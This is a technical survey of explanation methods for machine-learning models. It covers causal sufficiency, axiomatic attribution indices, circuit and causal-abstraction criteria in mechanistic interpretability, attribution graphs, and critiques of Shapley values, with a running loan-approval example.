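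Income and deposit are weakly sufficient here, so setting them produces approval if nobody interferes with the other variables. If the applicant hears only that they are enough, she may spend 20,000 of her savings and lose the loan. Direct sufficiency, which corresponds to the logical definition, rules out this outcome, and savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. Beckers recommends an intermediate notion, strong sufficiency, which also specifies the variables that people must leave alone. The bank would tell her that her income and deposit are enough provided she does not touch her savings.

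The causal structure also changes advice to rejected applicants. Someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 needs an income just above 100,000 if her savings stay fixed. If her savings rise with her income, an income just above 85,000 is enough. Running the model on altered inputs gives the first answer, but the second requires a causal model of her finances. Beckers assumes such a model is available and deterministic, and admits that complete ones are hard to obtain.

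Beckers defines a cause as part of a good sufficient explanation, meaning one with no superfluous facts or conditions. There must also be some other value of the cause that would not have made the explanation as good. Suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which save the building. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work, but the absence of a fire would have been sufficient whether or not they worked. Beckers therefore does not count the fire as a cause of the building's survival.

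If no input affects another, his three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and the causes are exactly the members of minimal sufficient reasons. Savings are then a cause of the applicant's approval. The accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Did savings cause the approval? |
|---|---|
| but-for test | only together with the guarantor |
| Mackie | no |
| actual cause, original definition | yes |
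| actual cause, revised definition | only together with the guarantor |
| part of a good sufficient explanation | yes |

The disagreement is about how to treat a factor that has a backup. A plain "yes" might make the applicant think she would lose the loan without her savings, and a plain "no" might suggest that she needed only an income. The joint verdict seems most useful to her because it shows that she needed at least one of the two.

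### Axioms for but-for causes

Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, keep the but-for test but apply it to sets. They call each minimal contrastive set a but-for cause, so the causes for the applicant with everything are {income} and {savings, guarantor}. Because a model can have exponentially many causes, they turn the list into scores in three ways:

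| Score | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains the feature. The Holler–Packel index counts the causes that contain it. The Deegan–Packel index also counts causes but divides each one equally among its members. Both of these indices include a factor of $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 1/4 for three features.

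All three scores treat features symmetrically and give zero to a feature that belongs to no cause. Three further axioms single out responsibility. Under the first, a feature's score depends only on the size of the smallest cause containing it, and a smaller size never gives a lower score. Under the second, a feature scores 1 if the only cause containing it is the feature by itself. The third limits how much merging features can raise their score, and requires the merged feature to score exactly the sum of its parts' scores if the parts together form a smallest cause for each of them. If savings and guarantor were merged, changing the merged feature alone could reverse the decision, so it would score 1. By symmetry, savings and guarantor each score 1/2.

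The other two indices satisfy an axiom called minimal monotonicity. A feature's score must not fall if the feature keeps all its causes and gains new ones, and it must stay the same if the causes don't change. Biradar and colleagues prove that only one index satisfies this axiom, symmetry and the zero-score axiom once we fix the sum of all features' scores. Fixing the sum as the combined size of the causes gives Holler–Packel, and fixing it as the number of causes gives Deegan–Packel.

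Completeness would fix the total score at 1, and they prove that no index can then satisfy the other axioms. To see why, suppose a bank requires only an income. Then {income} is the only cause of an approval, so income must score 1. If the bank requires both income and savings, the causes are {income} and {savings}. Income belongs to the same cause as before, so it must still score 1, and by symmetry savings must also score 1, which makes the total 2.

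Shapley values satisfy completeness but violate minimal monotonicity. Biradar and colleagues computed them for a rejected loan applicant, using a value function that is 1 for sets that can change the decision and 0 for the rest. They then deleted two of the bank's four approval rules. The number of causes containing age fell from three to two, but age's Shapley score rose from 0.417 to 0.666 because another feature had dropped out and no longer received a share of the total. This is a good reason not to compare Shapley scores across models as measures of a feature's causal role.

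The new indices also have problems. Ignoring the common factor, Deegan–Packel gives a score of 1 to a feature that can reverse the decision alone, which is lower than the 3/2 it gives to a feature that needs any one of three partners. In tests on 1,000 predictions of a small decision tree for census data, the top three features by Shapley score were a sufficient set 86.0% of the time, close to the best possible 86.2%. The figure was 80.4% for Responsibility and 40.3% for Holler–Packel. These results give little practical reason to replace Shapley values with the new indices when both use this value function.

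### When the order of checks matters

Biradar and colleagues look only at a model's inputs and output. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a case where this is not enough. A bank rejects every woman immediately and checks only men's credit scores. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without checking her score, so her gender seems to be the cause. But changing either feature alone would not get her the loan, and if each feature is set by a fair coin flip, Pearl's probability of necessity is 1/2 for both.

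Halpern's revised definition separates them by adding a variable for whether the applicant fails a credit check. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank approves her, so her gender is a cause.

Urbaniak and colleagues turn this idea into a graded score. They ask questions like Pearl's while holding different sets of variables at their actual values, then average the answers. Their method ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but reverses the order if it holds no variables fixed. On a small artificial model, its results matched those of actual causality in all ten checks. The method requires a causal model that can simulate these changes, and the analyst chooses the weights for the average.

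The cause of Alice's rejection also depends on how the bank programs its policy. A second bank could check credit first and then reject any women who pass. It would make the same decision as the first bank for every applicant, but the cause of Alice's rejection would be her credit. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for both banks, so a method that distinguishes these causes must violate that axiom and examine the steps inside the program.

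## Axioms for mechanistic explanations

Implementation invariance requires the same scores for the two banks that reject Alice, but a mechanistic explanation must distinguish them because it includes the order of the checks.

The two ways of programming the loan rule raise the same conflict. The nested program follows the rule as written. It first computes whether the applicant has backing, meaning savings or a guarantor, and then checks her income. The paired program checks "income and savings" and "income and guarantor" without ever computing whether she has backing.

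No single explanation has to meet both demands. Scores describe the function from inputs to outputs, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many algorithms can carry out the same function. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation's outputs agree with the model's, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps agree too. The explanation "Find out whether she has backing, then check income" has both kinds of faithfulness for the nested program, but only behavioural faithfulness for the paired one.

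### Three criteria for circuits

Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three influential criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The circuit they identified has 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others send a signal that suppresses repeated names, and the last ones copy the remaining name to the output.

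Let $F(C)$ be the average margin by which the model prefers the right name when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head outputs its average value. If $M$ is the whole model and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$, the criteria are:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Circuit completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
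- Minimality: for every part $v$ of the circuit, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The paired program shows why faithfulness is not enough. For the applicant with all three assets, the check for income and savings is enough for approval, so a circuit containing only that check is faithful. But if we disable the check, the circuit rejects her while the full program still approves her through the other check. The circuit therefore lacks circuit completeness. Adding the second check fixes this, and the second check satisfies minimality because removing it changes the decision once the first check is disabled.

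The 26 heads kept 87% of the model's margin. Circuit completeness is much harder to establish, because the 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and researchers can test only some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that the three criteria can conflict, so a circuit cannot always meet them all.

The criteria also specify little about what each part computes. When Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) sketched a stricter test of this circuit in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, they found two gaps in the circuit's description. It doesn't specify how the model combines several heads that do the same job, or whether the suppressing signal encodes the repeated name or the name's position.

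### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, compares a network with a simpler causal model. Researchers propose a few variables, such as income, backing and decision, and divide the network's internal values into groups, one for each variable. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its group.

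The usual test relies on activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with its value from another run. It has four steps:

1. Choose a base applicant and a source applicant.
2. Run the network on the source and record the internal values that correspond to backing.
3. Run the network on the base, but insert the recorded values.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model and compare the two decisions.

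Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the decisions agree. Suppose the base applicant has only an income and the source has only savings. The simple model and the nested program both combine the base's income with the source's backing and approve. In the paired program, the natural match for backing is the pair of checks. Both checks fail for the source because she has no income, so inserting their results leads to rejection. Over all 64 pairs of applicants, the nested program agrees with the simple model every time and the paired program agrees 40 times.

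Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether internal values are interchangeable when an explanation implies they are. If a group of values represents only backing, replacing it with the values from any other applicant with the same backing should not change the decision. The full method starts at the output and works backwards through every step of the explanation, drawing new inputs for each branch. With random applicants, the nested program's decisions never change, but replacing the two checks in the paired program changes 3/8 of its decisions, because the replacement may come from someone with a different income.

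Both methods evaluate an explanation by the network's output. Palumbo and colleagues object that this does not directly check whether the intermediate steps match. They discuss an example in which a network stores $1/x$ but is explained as storing $x$. Any two runs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so swapping values between them does not expose the error, and the explanation gets a perfect score under both methods.

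### Four axioms for steps and sequences

Palumbo and colleagues add direct checks of the intermediate steps. Their approach comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by approximating their behaviour. They divide the network into successive components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and write the explanation as a program with matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$.

The network computes with lists of numbers, while the explanation uses symbols such as "has backing". An abstraction map $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component $i$ into symbols, and a concretisation map $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. For example, if a network represents backing as a number between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i$ might map any number above 0.5 to "yes", and $\gamma_i$ might map "yes" to 1.

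Here $t_{\leq i}$ denotes the first $i$ components run in sequence, and $t_{>i}$ denotes the rest. Each equality below must hold at every $i$ with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ over inputs $x$ drawn from a stated distribution.

| Axiom | Equality |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\leq i}(x)) = h_{\leq i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\leq i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\leq i-1}(x)))$ |
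| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\leq i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\leq i-1}(x)))))$ |

Prefix equivalence tests whether the explanation, run from the beginning, predicts the network's state after each component. Component equivalence tests each step separately, starting it from the network's own previous state. The replaceability axioms test whether the network's final output stays the same when the explanation's result is written back into the network.

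We can apply these axioms to the claim that a loan program first computes income and backing and then approves applicants who have both. The nested program satisfies all four axioms without error. The first component of the paired program outputs the results of two checks, and if both fail, we cannot tell whether the applicant lacks an income or backing. With eight equally likely applicants, even the best abstraction map gets two of them wrong, so equivalence fails 25% of the time. Replaceability still holds without error, because the program always makes the right decision if $\gamma_1$ maps "income and backing" to one successful check and everything else to two failed checks.

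The replaceability axioms do not detect the difference because they insert only the values that the explanation predicts for the same applicant. Interchange interventions detect it by combining one applicant's income with another's backing.

### How errors build up

Small errors in individual components can add up over the sequence. Suppose each step is wrong for a different 1% of inputs. After ten steps, the explanation's state could be wrong for 10% of inputs, although every component passes with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

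The general bound has a short proof. The explanation is right after step $i + 1$ if it was right after step $i$ and component $i + 1$ passes its own check on that input. Each step therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the probability of error:

$$\Pr[\text{prefix } i \text{ is wrong}] \leq i\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 components, this bound guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the guarantee would be only about 37%. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues get a bound of this kind only if they assume that the two maps are inverses and that every component of the network is invertible, which ordinary networks rarely satisfy.

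The axioms are easy to test. We run the network and the explanation on a sample of inputs, which need no labels, and count the violations. This count follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit for the true violation rate with 95% confidence. If there are no violations among $n$ inputs, the limit is the $\varepsilon$ that solves $(1 - \varepsilon)^n = 0.05$. For 80,000 inputs, it is about 0.004%.

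### Results for two small networks

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as $(a \lor b) \land (b \lor \lnot c)$, and the network must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

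In their explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments, each responding to its own combination of assignments. The network then outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates.

| Axiom | Read clauses | Test assignments | Combine results |
|---|---|---|---|
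| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

A single $\varepsilon$ has to cover every entry, so the explanation as a whole is accurate only to within 18.2%. The large errors come from the neurons. The explanation uses small decision trees to predict which of the 34 are active, and a single wrong prediction counts as a failure.

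A simpler description lists a few assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. Its error limit for the neurons is 30.9%, much worse than that of the decision trees. But when the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with its predictions, the limit for changed outputs was 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. Anyone comparing only outputs would therefore choose the description that fits the neurons less well.

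The good replaceability results also depend on amplifying neuron activity. The abstraction map counts a neuron as active if its value exceeds 0.5, but the concretisation map sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the limit on changed outputs rises to 24.9% with the decision trees. The real network often adds up moderate activity from several neurons, so "any active neuron is enough" is an idealisation.

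In another experiment, the researchers replaced 1% of the clauses in the explanation's first step with random ones. The component checks on the later steps did not change, because those checks start from the network's own state. The prefix equivalence limit for the final step rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, still far below the roughly 10% of formulas with at least one wrong clause, because a wrong clause often leaves the answer unchanged.

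Palumbo and colleagues also tested an explanation that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023 for a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. In their account, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the largest total. Nanda and colleagues had given evidence for the separate components but not for the whole sequence. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations, which put an upper limit of 0.03% on the violation rate.

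This result is weaker than it looks because the check of the middle component's internal state was largely a check of outputs. The equivalence axioms require exact equality, which continuous values almost never satisfy, so the researchers had to decide which values to count as equal. For the middle component, they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on later outputs. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error limit was 100%.

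### What the four axioms leave out

Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms don't require that a person can understand the explanation, so a copy of the network, with maps that change nothing, satisfies all four perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues leave this requirement out because it is subjective and depends on the field. The axioms also place no limits on the maps, which could do part of the computation.

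Redundancy causes another problem in networks with parallel branches. Suppose two components each compute whether an applicant has backing, and either is enough for the right decision. An explanation could be wrong about both, and replacing them one at a time would never change the output. Replacing both at once would reveal the error. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that requires this replacement test for every combination of components, but they have no efficient way to check it.

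They also suggest that an explanation should compile into a network with the same architecture as the original or, more strictly, into the original network itself. This requirement would rule out explanations that the architecture could not implement, but it is hard to show in practice that an explanation meets it.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) focuses more on coverage. Its test requires a verified claim about every part of a model and every way the parts combine. If one part computes a health risk from age and another from blood pressure, the explanation must also establish whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. An attribution score alone fails this test because it doesn't show how the model uses a feature. Merry and colleagues present the test as a sufficient condition for explainability, not a necessary one. It works well for a regression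 with a few terms, but the standard of proof depends on what the audience accepts, so two audiences could disagree about whether the same model passes.

### Philosophical criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

- It is model-level: it explains the network and not a larger system that adds prompts, tools or several models.
- It is ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
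- It is causal-mechanistic: it traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- It is falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The first and last conditions are easy to check by reading the explanation, but the others require experiments. For claims that a network represents something, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If a pattern of activations represents savings, we should be able to predict an applicant's savings from the pattern, removing that information should make the network's decisions worse, and inserting the pattern from an applicant with savings should make the network treat an applicant without savings as if she had them. A pattern can pass the first test even if the network never uses the information.

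They also claim that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells or molecules, and the best level depends on the question. The axioms above cannot settle this dispute, because they apply only once someone has chosen the components. Allowing several divisions seems safer, provided that each one still has to pass causal tests.

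Several explanations may meet the four conditions, and two published accounts of the same network have contradicted each other. To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they regard as signs of truth. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data $x_1, \dots, x_n$ given the explanation $E$, and fruitfulness is the same probability for new data. Co-explanation measures how well the explanation connects observations:

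$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \cdots P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

Suppose we explain a bank's decisions by saying that it approves every applicant on half of all days and none on the other half. The probability that two applicants on the same day are both approved is then 1/2, whereas their separate probabilities multiply to 1/4, so the co-explanation is $\log 2$.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity. This criterion penalises explanations that stay accurate only by adding exceptions. But complexity can mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Any ranking by simplicity therefore depends on the chosen measure, while accuracy and fruitfulness can be tested once an explanation assigns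 probabilities to data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and falsifiability, but poorly for unification and appeal to general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. These criteria are useful for comparing explanations, but it is doubtful that simplicity indicates truth for trained networks. In the 2-SAT network, for example, the simpler account of the neurons was less accurate.

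### Interpretability as symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define interpretability relative to a particular user. A symmetry here is a change of representation that preserves something. They propose four:

- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the output.
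- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's concepts.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

For inference equivariance, let $\tau_X$ and $\tau_Y$ translate the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and let $f_h$ be the user's mental model. Translating the input and then predicting must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output:

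$$f_h(\tau_X(x)) = \tau_Y(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A user who thinks only in points could predict every decision of the loan rule by giving 2 points for an income and 1 each for savings and a guarantor, with a cut-off of 3. She could do this whichever program the bank runs, so this symmetry respects implementation invariance but cannot show that she understands the mechanism. Barbiero and colleagues agree that prediction is essential but not enough.

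They claim that all four symmetries are testable, but checking the first directly requires comparing predictions for every input. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have about $10^{30}$ possibilities. Information invariance is meant to reduce this number by replacing the input with a small summary. The reduction is legitimate if a developer builds a model that takes only the summary as input. For an existing network, someone first has to show that the summary loses nothing relevant, which is again a claim about every input.

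The framework is most useful as a guide for designing models. Its central claim, that these four symmetries are enough to define interpretability, is an unproven hypothesis. Barbiero and colleagues accept that other properties might require more symmetries.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution can also describe steps inside a network. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which score how much one feature contributes to another. These features are patterns that a separately trained model, called a cross-layer transcoder, finds in a language model's activations. Only a few are active at once, and people can often label them, for instance as "Texas" or "say a capital city".

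For a given prompt, the researchers replace part of the network's computation with these features. They hold the attention patterns, which determine where each word draws information from, at the values they had for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features, apart from a constant and error terms. The score of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

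where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the paths between the two features. Because the sum is linear, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give the same scores. The researchers then remove weak features and edges, and test the resulting explanation by suppressing or activating features in the original network.

An error node supplies the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce the network's activations. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they mark computation that the graph does not explain. Without them, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer network predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

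Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by dividing each attention score among pairs of features.

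## Do attribution scores measure sufficiency?

For the applicant with a debt and a guarantor, the debt rule has one minimal sufficient reason, {guarantor}. Her debt does not help guarantee approval, but it has a nonzero Shapley score. If fair coin flips replace the missing features, revealing the debt first lowers the probability of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, and revealing it after the guarantor changes nothing. The debt's Shapley score is the average of these two changes, −1/8. The guarantor's score is 3/8.

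In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) regard results like this as proof that SHAP misleads people. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In their view, a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

### Errors in both directions

A relevant feature can also score zero. The bank from the earlier example looks only at an applicant's savings if she has a job, and only at whether she has a guarantor if she does not. Huang and Marques-Silva use the same rule, though not the bank example. For an applicant with a job, savings and a guarantor, the minimal sufficient reasons are {job, savings} and {savings, guarantor}, so her job is relevant. But learning that she has a job raises the probability of approval by 1/4 if we know only that she has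 savings, and lowers it by 1/4 if we know only that she has a guarantor. In all other cases it changes nothing, so the job scores 0.

With four features, both errors can occur at once. Suppose a rule rejects only two of the 16 possible inputs, (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 4 is irrelevant but scores −1/12, while features 2 and 3 are relevant and score 0. Huang and Marques-Silva found other four-feature rules with this problem by searching truth tables with a computer.

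Non-zero scores for irrelevant features are common in small rules. With three yes/no features, 127 rules approve the applicant who has all three and reject at least one other applicant. If each feature's value is an independent fair coin flip, 66 of these rules give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score. Only nine give a relevant feature a score of zero, and none gives an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. By symmetry, the proportions are the same for every other applicant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that rules with such errors exist for any number of features. The errors therefore don't disappear in larger models, but the proof doesn't show how often they occur in trained ones.

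*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more striking example with a numerical output. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the model outputs 3/2 when the second feature is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, yet it scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. The paper also constructs a continuous model with bounded slopes that has the same problem.

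We can repair this example by replacing the output with 1 if it equals the original prediction and 0 otherwise. The first feature then scores 1/2 and the second scores 0. The same step doesn't repair the debt rule, because its output already has this form and debt's score stays at −1/8.

### Average changes in sufficiency

A defender of SHAP can reply that −1/8 is correct for what it measures, which is the average change in the probability of approval when we learn the value of debt. The debt rule does use debt, and the null player axiom requires a score of zero only for features that never change the value function.

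Watson and colleagues show that, for an approved applicant, $v(S)$ is the probability that the features in $S$ are sufficient for approval. Each difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is therefore how much adding feature $i$ changes this probability, and the Shapley value averages these changes. Debt gets a negative score because, on average, adding it makes the other known features less likely to be sufficient.

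Strict sufficiency affects the score only indirectly. Once the known features guarantee the decision, adding another changes nothing, so every non-zero term comes from adding a feature to a set that is not yet sufficient. A feature can change the probability of approval when added to many such sets without belonging to any minimal sufficient reason. Watson and colleagues consider the averaging a disadvantage because it includes sets that nobody would offer as an explanation.

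The reply is a successful defence of the mathematics, but it is also a concession that a Shapley score does not identify the features that guarantee a prediction. Part of the dispute comes from the ambiguity of the word "influence". Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier work on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. A feature with "no influence" could be one the model never uses, or one that is irrelevant to this applicant's decision.

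Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. This is reasonable for studies that took a high score to mean that a feature guaranteed an outcome, but less convincing for studies that used the scores only to describe average changes in a model's output.

### Putting sufficiency into the value function

The critics keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a value function must have to avoid these errors. One that has them is

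$$v(S) = 1 \text{ if } S \text{ is sufficient}, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For the debt rule, this gives debt a score of 0 and the guarantor a score of 1. Scores are never negative, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features to it. They also depend only on whether the prediction changes, so renaming or renumbering a model's outputs has no effect.

The new scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, adding it to the rest of that reason makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is positive. Conversely, suppose adding a feature to some set makes the set sufficient. The enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient reason, and that reason must include the feature, because the set was not sufficient without it.

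Even so, the scores do not show which sets of features are sufficient. Under the loan rule, income, savings and guarantor get 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They get the same scores at the second bank, which approves anyone with an income or with both savings and a guarantor. But an income alone guarantees approval only at the second bank.

Létoffé and colleagues describe nuSHAP, a tool that estimates these scores. For complex models, it tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample. They compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong given the result for irises. Low overlap also doesn't show which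 ranking is better, because the tools measure different things.

### Sufficiency and necessity in one number

The two banks get equal scores because the sufficient sets of one are the contrastive sets of the other, and Shapley's formula gives the same scores whether $v$ is 1 for sufficient sets or for contrastive ones. To see why, take any order of the features in which adding income makes the set of known features sufficient. A set is sufficient exactly when the remaining features are not contrastive, so in the reverse order, adding income makes the set of known features contrastive. Shapley's formula averages over all orders, so reversing them doesn't change the scores.

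Bharti and colleagues' theorem in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* also shows how Shapley values combine the two notions. In its game between a set $S$ and the remaining features, where the payoff is $-|f(x) - v(S)|$, there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of $S$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|f(x) - v(\emptyset)| - |f(x) - v(S)|\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|f(x) - v(N \setminus S)|.$$

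The first term is large if $S$ is nearly sufficient, meaning that $S$ alone brings the output close to the prediction. The second term is large if the output without $S$ is far from the prediction. By the triangle inequality, the distance in the second term is at least $|f(x) - v(\emptyset)| - \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$. Substituting this gives the paper's lower bound on the Shapley value, which weights the sufficiency and necessity distances equally.

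With an all-zero baseline, income scores 1/2 against the other two features at both banks. Under the loan rule, the score comes entirely from the second term, because income alone has no effect but removing it reverses the decision. At the second bank, it comes entirely from the first term, because income alone is enough and the other two features can replace it.

### Scores built from lists of reasons

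Another approach is to list the minimal sufficient reasons and calculate scores from the list. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with an applicant who qualifies for a loan in three ways: her age and educational purpose together, her credit score alone, or her bank balance alone. If the bank gives her only the first reason, she cannot tell that her credit score mattered.

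They apply to reasons the three indices that Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick applied to contrastive sets. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel count the reasons that contain a feature, and responsibility depends on the smallest of those reasons. The table shows the two counts divided by the number of reasons, which is two at each bank, and lists scores in the order income, savings, guarantor.

| Score | Loan rule | Second bank |
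|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of sufficiency | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Holler–Packel, as a share of reasons | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel, as a share of reasons | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

A feature whose share of reasons is 1 belongs to every sufficient set, so it is indispensable. A feature with a responsibility of 1 is sufficient alone. These two scores therefore show that income is indispensable under the loan rule and sufficient alone at the second bank. Neither the Shapley value nor the Deegan–Packel index can show this.

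Each index also has weaknesses. For the applicant with three ways to qualify, Holler–Packel gives age and credit score the same value, although only credit score is sufficient on its own. The responsibility index avoids this problem but uses only the smallest reason containing each feature, so it does not reflect income's special role under the loan rule.

The axioms that uniquely determine each index are the same as for contrastive sets, with reasons in place of causes. The axioms for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel differ only in the total that the scores must add up to. Before we divide by the number of reasons, this total is the combined size of all reasons for Holler–Packel and the number of reasons for Deegan–Packel.

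The choice between the two counts therefore depends on what the total should be, and an applicant has no obvious reason to prefer one total to the other. Biradar and colleagues also report that their indices detected biases in models that SHAP and LIME missed, which is a better practical argument for using the indices.

### Credit for sets that are not sufficient

All the scores in the table treat insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that some of these sets come closer to a guarantee than others. Under the loan rule, fixing income comes closer than fixing no features because it prevents one of the two minimal changes that lead to rejection.

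Their method, AxFi, starts from the minimal contrastive sets. Suppose there are $k$ of them, and let $w_Y$ be the number of altered inputs that change the prediction by changing exactly the features in $Y$. The value of a set $S$ is the sum of $w_Y/k$ over every $Y$ that shares a feature with $S$, because fixing the shared feature blocks those inputs. Each $Y$ contributes a simple game in which any one member earns the full amount, so symmetry divides it equally. By linearity, the Shapley value is

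$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{Y \ni i} \frac{w_Y}{|Y|}.$$

The weights matter most for features with more than two values. In an example with three features, every pair is a minimal sufficient reason, so scores based on reasons are the same for all three features. The minimal contrastive sets are also the three pairs, but {1, 2} covers one altered input, {1, 3} covers four and {2, 3} covers two. AxFi therefore gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The number of altered inputs depends on how finely the features are divided, since splitting one value into ten creates more of them. The implementation reduces this problem by using the proportion of altered inputs that change the prediction instead of their number.

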